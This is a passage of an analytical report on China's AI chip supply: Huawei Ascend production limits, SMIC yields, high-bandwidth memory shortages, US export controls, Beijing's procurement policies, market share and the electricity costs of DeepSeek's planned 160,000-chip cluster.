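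In June, Feng reported that Chinese chip makers had succeeded in serving models but were struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, 2026). Some companies have used Chinese chips for both. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips (华侨网, *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT*, 2026). Training on domestic hardware is therefore possible, though Meituan's success shows little about how much extra time and money it took.

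Reports differ on whether DeepSeek plans to train on Huawei's chips. A source told Bloomberg in September that the company had no current plans to train on the 950DT, but 赵 cites several sources who say it will train a future model on the next generation of Ascend chips. Both could be right, since Huawei's next generation is the 960.

### What 160,000 chips would add

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Based on the live revenue figures, these would be equivalent to about 59,000 Blackwell chips. The data centre would have 88 times as many chips as DeepSeek used on average in February 2025.

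The measured speeds allow a rough estimate of how many people the chips could serve. An average request on V4.1-Flash has about 2,760 new input tokens, which one 950DT processes in 0.11 seconds. If the model replies with 500 tokens, as in the earlier agent example, decode takes another 0.06 seconds of a chip's time at 8,400 tokens a second. At 80 per cent load, the request occupies a chip for about 0.21 seconds, and an agent task of 50 such requests occupies it for about 10 seconds.

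Running around the clock, 160,000 chips could complete about 1.3 billion of these tasks a day, enough for roughly 130 million people to each give an agent ten tasks. The chips would process 6.6 quadrillion tokens a day, almost all from the cache, compared with China's total consumption of about 500 trillion a day in June 2026. The figure is more plausible given that DeepSeek had already reported 155 trillion tokens a day from a single cluster running V4.1-Flash. By the same calculation, about 3,700 950DTs could handle that cluster's load.

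The estimate is close to the best case, and any of several changes would lower it a lot:

| Change | People served, at ten agent tasks a day each |
|---|---|
| None | about 130 million |
| Demand at the busiest hour is twice the average | about 65 million |
| The cache covers only 56 per cent of input, as in February 2025 | about 13 million |
| The model has as many active parameters as Kimi K3 | about 13 million |

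The last row assumes that the time per token grows in proportion to the number of active parameters, which is only approximately true. DeepSeek would probably use some of the chips for its larger V4-Pro model, so the real number should be well below the figure in the first row.

Huawei may also take more than a year to deliver all the chips DeepSeek ordered, because it has other customers and can't make enough 950DTs, partly due to a memory shortage, according to Bloomberg's sources in Сизов (2026), *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. By then, China's token consumption may be many times higher.

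## What limits production of Chinese AI chips

Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that its supply of AI chips couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). A finished AI chip combines parts from several factories, so a shortage of one part leaves the others unused. For Huawei's best chips, the scarcest part is probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

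### From wafers to finished chips

A foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Over several months it builds the circuits layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A single defect can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. Meanwhile, a memory maker produces the HBM stacks. A packaging company then mounts the dies and stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The chipmaker tests each finished chip and throws away the failures.

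Two formulas describe the output:

*working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield*

*finished chips = share that survive packaging × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)*

Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight memory stacks and two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each. About 80 such dies fit on a wafer, so a foundry making 10,000 wafers a month for this chip would produce about 9.6 million dies a year. If 40 per cent of the dies work, the foundry would have 3.84 million working dies, enough for 1.92 million chips. If 90 per cent of those chips survive packaging, 1.73 million would be usable.

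If Huawei has only 2 million memory stacks, however, it can assemble 250,000 chips, of which 225,000 survive packaging. Almost seven eighths of the working dies go unused. The table shows how many chips the same 10,000 wafers a month would give at other yields and with more memory:

| Yield of processor dies | 2 million stacks | 8 million stacks | 16 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 225,000 | 864,000 | 864,000 |
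| 40% | 225,000 | 900,000 | 1,730,000 |
| 60% | 225,000 | 900,000 | 1,800,000 |

Tripling the die yield adds no chips if only 2 million memory stacks are available, but with 16 million stacks, raising the yield from 20 to 40 per cent doubles output. Packaging losses reduce output in every case, because each failure wastes two good dies and eight stacks.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without the best machines

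A foundry prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure depends on the light and the lens:

*half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses, and *k* depends on the process and rarely falls below about 0.28. The most advanced foundries use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has to use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so it can print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres. The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip needs about 20. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips and no longer describes the size of any part.)

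SMIC gets around this by patterning the same layer several times. It can divide the lines between two masks and print one set in the gaps of the other, but the second exposure must line up with the first to within a few nanometres. Or it can print widely spaced lines, coat both sides of each one with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines of film for every printed one. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

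These extra steps take up machine time. A machine that can do 6,000 exposures a day can finish 150 wafers that need 40 exposures each, but only 100 that need 60. The foundry also needs more rounds of coating, etching and cleaning, and each round can introduce defects. If 40 extra steps each ruin half a per cent of the remaining dies, a yield of 50 per cent falls to 41 per cent.

Chipmakers can still get good yields with DUV machines. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) attributes SMIC's poor yields to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Huawei's AI chips had risen from about 20 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year.

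Smaller dies help because each one is less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random:

*yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)*

A yield of 40 per cent on a 665-square-millimetre die implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, the Ascend 950's smaller dies would do much better:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each processor die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
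| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 40% | 58% |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging | 16 | 41 |

Because Huawei shrank its dies, it could get about two and a half times as many chips from each wafer, which may be worth more to it than the arithmetic speed it gave up.

### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's stock of Taiwanese dies

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. It leaves out the factories they believe Huawei is building and running through other companies. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest buyer.

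Huawei's AI chips need only part of this capacity. At a yield of 40 per cent, SMIC could make a million 910C dies a year with about 2,600 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of its expected capacity at the end of 2025. A supply of 20,000 wafers a month would hold only about 1.6 million dies of this size. At the same yield, 640,000 of those would work, enough for 3.8 million 910Cs a year at two dies each, before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues therefore can't be right that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month.

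SMIC has to divide its wafers between AI chips and other products, and phone processors have been more profitable. They are much smaller, so more fit on a wafer and a larger share of them work. SMIC also makes chips for Cambricon and other Chinese AI chip designers.

Until recently, Huawei depended heavily on dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues wrote that it had obtained more than 2.9 million of them in violation of US export controls, and they expected the stock to last until about mid-2026. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had put the number at more than two million.

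This stock makes Huawei's past sales a poor guide to how many chips SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together, those chips contain about 2 million dies. In principle, TSMC's dies could have supplied both years' chips with some left over.

### How the equipment controls limit SMIC

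SMIC has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML, the only company that makes them, to ship one to China. Since October 2022, the United States has also required licences for American equipment that Chinese factories would use to make advanced processors. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended these controls to more equipment made in other countries with US technology.

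The United States has usually exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from such rules because their governments run their own controls. According to Patel and colleagues, those governments often adopt Washington's changes about six months later or not at all. Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of machines. They can still buy many DUV machines legally. ASML's NXT:1980, for example, can make 7-nanometre chips, and in 2025 ASML could sell it to some SMIC factories.

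US export restrictions also depend on who owns a factory. SMIC and Huawei are both on the Entity List, a US blacklist of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list, which would have covered many of their subsidiaries. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary that isn't itself on the list can buy some equipment that its parent can't.

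The controls therefore slow SMIC down and make each wafer more expensive, but they haven't stopped it from making 7-nanometre chips or adding capacity. They matter more for later generations, because without EUV the finer circuits of 5-nanometre chips need even more exposures, while Nvidia can move to newer TSMC processes as they become available.

### Why high-bandwidth memory is hard to make

An HBM stack typically contains eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the same type of memory that computers and phones use, on top of a base die. The maker grinds each DRAM die thinner than a human hair, cuts thousands of tiny holes through it and fills them with copper to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then joins the layers so that the wires line up.

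A company that makes good DRAM can still have trouble making HBM, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98 per cent chance of going on correctly, 85 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work. At 95 per cent per layer, that falls to 66 per cent, or 54 per cent for twelve-layer stacks.

On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on every type of HBM then in production, but it did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million stacks in total, and China had obtained 13 million from all sources, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

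Some high-bandwidth memory (HBM) kept reaching China after the export ban. The ban exempted memory mounted on a chip, so companies could attach HBM to a worthless chip and ship the two together. Patel and colleagues identified such a trade involving the Taiwanese companies CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, and believe it stopped after they exposed it, but they don't rule out other smuggling.

They expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but their own figures leave some doubt about the date. If a 910B uses four stacks, half as many as a 910C, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 used about 7.9 million of the 13 million stacks. The remaining 5 million would be enough for 640,000 more 910Cs. Other Chinese designers also used HBM, and packaging failures must have wasted some, so the real surplus was probably smaller. But under modestly different assumptions, Huawei would be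 able to continue production for months longer.

### CXMT's progress

China's best hope for domestic HBM is CXMT, its leading DRAM maker. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought CXMT would probably manage to make HBM3E that year, which is the type Nvidia uses in the H200.

CXMT has more than enough ordinary DRAM capacity to make 2 million eight-layer HBM stacks a year. Patel and colleagues expected its capacity to reach 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15 per cent of world production. If one wafer yields 300 good HBM dies, the stacks would take about 4,400 wafers a month, less than 2 per cent of that capacity. The hard part is converting production lines, making the vertical wires and stacking the dies reliably. If CXMT solved those problems, it could make tens of millions of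 stacks a year using less than half its wafers.

US controls cover some of the machines for stacking HBM, but CXMT bought several years' worth of equipment in 2024, expecting the United States to blacklist it. It could still buy advanced tools for making the vertical wires in the stack from Japanese suppliers. Using slower, older stacking machines would add little to the cost, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are developing the same steps, so controls on CXMT alone would not stop other companies from finishing the memory.

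CXMT was still behind on HBM in late 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although China's big memory makers were having a record year. Their success in ordinary memory may slow the move to HBM, since wafers CXMT uses to learn to make HBM can't go to products that already sell well.

### Huawei's own memory

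Huawei already ships chips with what it calls its own HBM, but it hasn't named the factory that makes it. The memory might come from a Chinese supplier, old imported stock, smuggling or some combination, so outsiders can't tell whether Huawei can increase the supply or is using up a stock it can't replace.

DeepSeek's planned order gives some idea of how much memory Huawei needs. Each Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory. If Huawei uses 16-gigabyte stacks, as in the 910C, it needs nine per chip, or 1.44 million for the 160,000 chips DeepSeek wants. That is nearly three quarters of CXMT's expected output for 2026. Larger stacks would reduce the number needed but be harder to make.

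Huawei's next chips will need even more HBM. The company has brought forward the training version of the Ascend 960 by nine months, Peddie reports. The specifications Huawei announced in 2025 gave the 960 twice the 950DT's memory, so the same supply of HBM would be enough for only half as many chips. In early December 2026, Huawei asked potential customers for the Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). A large internet company may have a stockpile or find a supplier, but an independent lab such as Moonshot would probably struggle to do either.

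Huawei's longer-term answer is a new memory design. According to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), the draft programme for a leading chip conference in February 2027 includes a Huawei paper on the design. Each stack has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, the newest standard. Memory speed is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each, so Huawei could match an HBM4 stack with connections half as fast. That would suit a manufacturer whose DRAM is slower than Samsung's.

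To build the stack, Huawei's researchers bond five whole wafers together before cutting them, joining the copper on each wafer directly without solder. This allows very dense connections but lowers the yield, because bad dies can't be tested for and discarded before stacking, as they can when dies are stacked individually. If 80 per cent of the dies on each wafer work, only about a third of the stacks will have five good layers, unless spare circuits can replace faulty ones. A conference paper can show that the design works in a laboratory, but it is little help in predicting when a factory could make millions.

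### What the November 2026 rule changed for Chinese designers

Besides SMIC, TSMC has made advanced chips for Chinese designers. Some still used its 7-nanometre process before November 2026, according to a Reuters source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The rule that restricts remote access to chips abroad also blocked most of this production.

The restrictions build on BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in response to the discovery that TSMC had made dies for Huawei. Under that rule, a foundry must assume that any processor it makes with 16-nanometre technology or better is a restricted AI chip. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, the requirement also covers companies that package and test chips for others.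 A manufacturer can ship such a chip without a licence only if it has evidence that the assumption is wrong.

ETNews' *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), from a Korean technology newspaper, sets out three ways to provide that evidence and what the new rule did to each:

| Evidence | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then, for designers in China, its subsidiaries abroad and several other countries |
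|---|---|---|
| The US government has approved or authorised the designer | Accepted | Accepted |
| The foundry has checked the chip itself | Accepted | Not accepted |
| An approved packaging company has confirmed that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Accepted | Not accepted |

The other countries include the five to which the same rule restricts chip shipments. According to ETNews, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia that would split an AI chip into pieces with fewer than 30 billion transistors each and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. For comparison, an H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

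The Straits Times reported that no mainland Chinese company was on the US government's list of approved designers. Under a rule BIS (2026) issued in April, designers can apply until 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. Authorisation is of little use if a designer's chip really is a powerful AI processor, because the chip would still need a licence.

TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter. The affected designers can generally use only its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and their chips can't use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC must also examine customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes more closely. Samsung reportedly suspended some shipments too, according to the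 Straits Times.

If Huawei is short of memory, losing access to foreign dies reduces its AI chip output only slightly in the short term. The loss is a much bigger problem for smaller designers without a guaranteed share of SMIC's capacity, which may have memory and customers but no factory that can make their processors.

The new rule could still hurt Huawei indirectly. In 2025, Patel and colleagues pointed out that SMIC could devote more capacity to AI because TSMC made other Chinese companies' phone processors. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) notes that the rule also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. If the designers of those chips turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same wafers. Phone makers, however, can still buy finished processors from approved designers such as MediaTek.

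Patel and colleagues also believed that Huawei was using shell companies to get TSMC to make its network switches and server processors. If the new checks stop that, SMIC will have to make those parts too, and a supernode needs many of them.

The rule may be hard to enforce if it relies on foundries to find out who is behind each customer. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained that manufacturers no longer knew whether they had to check certain designers outside China. He warned that this kind of export had allowed Huawei to obtain millions of chips. The new rule removes that uncertainty, but a well-disguised shell company with an American or European address could still go undetected.

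### Why estimates of output differ so much

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times had reported in February that Huawei planned to make 400,000, of which 100,000 would be 910Cs. Patel and colleagues later put the figure at 805,000 and called the official estimate far too low.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than 300,000 chips if it had to rely on Chinese memory, but more than 5 million if memory were unlimited.

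| Estimate | Year | Huawei AI chips | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | at most 200,000 | Huawei's production capacity |
| Financial Times | 2025 | 400,000 | Huawei's plan early in the year |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | TSMC dies and stockpiled memory |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 1,175,000 | No shortage of memory |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000, counting only 910Cs | Huawei's plan |
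| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Memory only from CXMT |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | over 5,000,000 | No shortage of memory |

Sources may disagree about 2025 largely because they count different things. At 40 per cent yield, 200,000 910Cs require about 1,000 wafers a month, roughly 2 per cent of SMIC's expected advanced capacity. Kessler's number could be right for chips made entirely in China if SMIC was giving Huawei very few wafers or had very low yields, but it is hard to reconcile with Huawei's total shipments if Huawei was also using up millions of dies from TSMC. An official who argues that the controls work also has a reason to prefer a low number, and Huawei has a reason to announce ambitious plans.

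Memory accounts for nearly all the difference between the estimates for 2026. Yield determines whether the highest estimate is realistic. To make 5 million 910Cs at a yield of 40 per cent, SMIC would need about 26,000 wafers a month, more than two fifths of its expected capacity. At 20 per cent, it would need 52,000, leaving almost no capacity for phone chips or other chip designers.

The forecast of fewer than 300,000 chips also assumed that Huawei would keep making the 910C, which has eight HBM stacks per chip. Instead, in early 2026 Huawei released the Ascend 950PR, which uses cheaper memory that may not be HBM. Huawei can therefore make many more chips than its HBM supply would allow. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for serving leading models at scale. More 950PRs would help with prefill but wouldn't solve a shortage of chips for decode. The 2026 total for Ascend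 chips depends heavily on how many are 950PRs.

Forecasts for 2027 are more uncertain. If SMIC reaches 80,000 wafers a month and uses a quarter of them for Ascend 950s, it would get enough dies for 9.8 million chips at the yield estimated earlier. If these were all 950DTs, which use nine HBM stacks each, they would need 89 million stacks, more than 40 times CXMT's expected output in 2026. With 20 million stacks, China could make at most 2.2 million 950DTs. Production in 2027 therefore depends mainly on how quickly China learns to make HBM, unless Huawei again chooses a chip that can do without it.

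### Higher prices

The shortage also shows in prices. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese AI chips cost 20 to 50 per cent more in September 2026 than two months earlier. Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Cambricon asked 20 to 30 per cent more for its next chip, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices.

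CNews attributes the price increases largely to the rising cost of memory from global suppliers. The two Huawei chips support this explanation because they differ mainly in memory, and the one with faster memory costs three times as much. Part of that difference may be extra profit, as customers have few other chips for decode. The 950PR's price also rose by a third, so the problem isn't limited to HBM.

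The earlier comparison with the B200 assumed that Huawei's 950DT cost $20,000. If the 950DT costs 250,000 yuan and a B200 costs $40,000, DeepSeek would earn about 60 per cent less per dollar spent on the 950DT than on the B200, instead of a quarter less. DeepSeek could still recover the price of a 950DT in about three months of operation, before other costs, so it has good reason to buy at the higher price.

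Demand is likely to rise further. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may give Chinese suppliers up to half its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). At September's price, 15 billion yuan would buy 60,000 950DTs, more than a third of DeepSeek's planned order. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting spending to domestic chips, including their own designs. But AsiaOne's sources said Chinese factories can't keep up with demand, so the extra spending may at first raise prices more than output.

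## State policy, data centres and electricity in China

Chinese internet companies are moving their chip budgets to domestic suppliers partly because the government wants them to. The government has published few of its instructions, and journalists learned of most of them from unnamed officials and company staff, so the exact terms are often uncertain.

### How Beijing steers orders to domestic chips

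Beijing reacted mildly when Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it could sell the H20 in China again. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated that China opposed the politicisation of trade and declined to comment on the chip, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. Chinese companies rushed to order the H20, since most in the industry considered it the best chip they could get for serving models. But American officials had described it as a weakened product whose sale would hold Huawei back, and their remarks spread on Chinese social media.

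On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told the largest internet companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers had tightened checks on shipments at major ports.

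Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) notes that by the time Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip, China was encouraging companies to use domestic designs. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officials had told import agents the H200 wasn't permitted. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August. Beijing therefore seems to control imports case by case rather than ban them completely.

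Other measures guarantee Chinese chips a market or make them cheaper to use:

| Date | Measure | Published or reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | A third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan for the semiconductor industry | Published in the company register |
| January 2025 | A national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan | Published in the company register |
| November 2025 | A ban on foreign AI chips in new state-funded data centres | Reported by Reuters |
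| November 2025 | Discounts of up to half on electricity for large data centres that use domestic chips, in provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Reported by the Financial Times |
| December 2025 | Huawei and Cambricon AI chips on a list of approved products for public bodies | Reported by the Financial Times |
| June 2026 | A draft plan for a national network of AI data centres, using at least 80 per cent domestic technology | Reported by Bloomberg |

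*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) also links to a report that China had added domestic AI chips to its "secure and reliable" procurement list. This may be the same list as December's.

The rule for state-funded data centres could affect much of the market, because local governments have helped pay for many of China's data centres. According to Reuters, projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects closer to completion.

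The draft plan is the largest of these measures. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, is drafting it, according to PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*, which retells Bloomberg's report. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and the network would link them by 2028.

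### What it costs to turn Nvidia's chips away

Beijing's policy gives Chinese chip designers and factories more reason to invest, since they can expect to sell what they make, and gives programmers more reason to write software for Chinese chips. At a press session in September 2026, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, said software had been the Ascend's first obstacle. Eric Xu, the Huawei chairman who presented the Ascend roadmap, said Chinese chips might be less advanced but their supply was at least assured. ifeng published the transcript.

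In the short term, though, the policy reduces the number of tokens China can serve. Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, so a company that gives up an H200 can't simply buy an Ascend instead. By May 2026, BIS had approved about 800,000 more chips than Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter. If Beijing's discouragement accounts for a quarter of that gap, Chinese companies went without about 200,000 chips because of it, more than the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install.

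Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on what limits domestic production. If manufacturers are holding back because they doubt customers will buy their chips, a protected market should lead them to expand. If they can't get high-bandwidth memory, more orders will mostly raise prices until Chinese companies learn to make the memory themselves. The price rises of 2026 suggest that weak demand was no longer the problem. Protection may still matter later, if the US government allows Nvidia to sell enough good chips to win back its Chinese customers.

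### How much of the market Chinese chips have won

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told AP that the company had about 95 per cent of China's advanced AI chip market before the export controls. By May 2026, he was putting its share at zero. Outside estimates agree that Nvidia has lost most of the market, but they give different numbers:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
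| TrendForce, June 2026 | Foreign suppliers' share of AI servers | 34% | 21% |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | Foreign suppliers' share of AI chips | – | about 10% |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of AI chips | 40% | 8% |
| Guancha.cn | Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped | 55% | – |

The first row comes from Deng (2026), *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, and the others come from Tom's Hardware. In TrendForce's June forecast, chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon have 56 per cent of the market in 2026, and chips that internet companies design for themselves have 23 per cent. TrendForce's August forecast is much worse for Nvidia and AMD, but it may cover a narrower market.

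The figures for 2025 differ partly because a company's share of chips shipped can differ from its share of money or computing power. Guancha.cn counted about 4 million AI chips shipped that year. The three largest suppliers were Nvidia with 2.2 million, Huawei with 812,000 and Alibaba's T-Head with 265,000. If all of Nvidia's chips had been H20s and all of Huawei's had been Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's would have had nearly twice the total arithmetic power of Nvidia's but less than a third of the total memory bandwidth. Huawei would then have led in capacity for prefill, and Nvidia would have been far ahead for decode. The real shipments were more mixed, but the example shows how either company can appear to lead the market, depending on the measure.

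Huawei's Xu said at the press session on 17 September 2026 that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia's share in China by Huawei's own figures, though he said data on Nvidia's share was hard to collect. He gave no numbers and didn't say whether he meant chips, revenue or computing power.

The claim is very plausible for sales in 2026. Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of the year, and it sold roughly 80,000 under licence in the following quarter. Xu said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its supernodes that hold up to 384 910C chips each, up from just over 300 a year earlier. If the roughly 700 supernodes added that year were all full-sized, they alone contained about 270,000 chips. But the claim doesn't cover smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, or the many Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years and still use.

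### Why electricity limits China less than chips do

China had about 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, roughly 540 more than a year earlier, according to its National Energy Administration. The International Energy Agency estimates that the country's data centres used about 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1 per cent of national consumption. It expected their annual use to rise by 175 terawatt-hours by 2030, which is less than the growth in China's total consumption in 2025 alone.

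Buildings aren't especially scarce either. In mid-2025, the industry ministry counted 10.85 million standard racks in Chinese data centres. The ministry usually defines a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so together they could supply about 27 gigawatts to servers of all kinds. Some of these data centres would need stronger power lines and better cooling to hold modern AI chips, which draw far more power per rack. Those upgrades usually take less time than setting up a new chip factory.

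The draft data-centre plan would strain China's supply of memory far more than its supply of electricity. If half of the plan's 2 trillion yuan went on chips, and four fifths of that on domestic ones, the domestic share would buy 3.2 million 950DTs at September's price of 250,000 yuan each. These would need about 4.7 gigawatts, or 0.12 per cent of China's generating capacity, if each drew as much power as a 910C does in Huawei's supernode. They would also need about 29 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which would take CXMT more than 14 years to make at the rate analysts had expected for 2026. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, also warns that limited chip production could delay the plan beyond 2028.

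Power can still be a problem in particular places. Much of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which generate only part of the time, while data centres run day and night. The best wind and solar sites are often far from the big coastal cities. Liao said that the state plans the grid connections of most data centres, and that about 200,000 chips was a relatively conservative number for a single campus. At the 910C's power draw, that many chips would use about 290 megawatts. Based on DeepSeek's tests, they would do the work of about 74,000 Nvidia B200s, so a limit on one site's power restricts a Chinese lab's computing more than it would restrict that of a lab with Nvidia chips. This matters mainly for training, because a lab can divide its serving among several sites.

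### The power bill for the same output

At the 37 per cent ratio from DeepSeek's live figures, matching 1,000 B200s would take about 2,700 950DTs. Assume that electricity costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that the chips run all year, and that a B200 costs $40,000:

| | B200 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Power per chip | 2.17 kW | 1.46 kW |
| Total power | 2.2 MW | 3.9 MW |
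| Electricity per year | 19 GWh | 35 GWh |
| Electricity bill per year | 9.5 million yuan | 17.3 million yuan |
| Price of the chips | about 270 million yuan | about 675 million yuan |

The Huawei system's extra electricity costs 7.8 million yuan a year, about 1 per cent of what its chips cost. At that rate, the extra electricity would take about 50 years to cost as much as the extra spending on chips. The real difference in power is probably somewhat larger, because the B200 figure includes cooling, while the Huawei figure is an estimate for the older 910C's supernode and excludes the rest of the data centre.

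A 50 per cent discount would cut the Huawei system's electricity bill to about 8.6 million yuan, slightly less than the Nvidia system's at full price. The discounts roughly cancel the Huawei system's disadvantage in electricity but do little to offset the price of the chips. They may matter more for older or weaker chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that domestic chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than the H20 to produce the same number of tokens.

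DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would draw about 233 megawatts, compared with 128 megawatts for the B200s that could do the same work. The extra 105 megawatts would be small for China as a whole, which added more than 5,000 times that much generating capacity in 2025.

### Idle chips in the middle of a shortage

In July 2026, the month Moonshot stopped taking subscribers, some Chinese AI chips were largely idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced computing capacity alongside underused low- and mid-range capacity. Liang attributes the idle capacity to incompatible software, weak coordination between supply and demand, and poor scheduling.

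Local governments and companies in China rushed to build AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, often before they had customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that data centres in western China were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. Some idle time is normal, but a centre that raised its use from 25 to 50 per cent would do twice as much work with the same chips.

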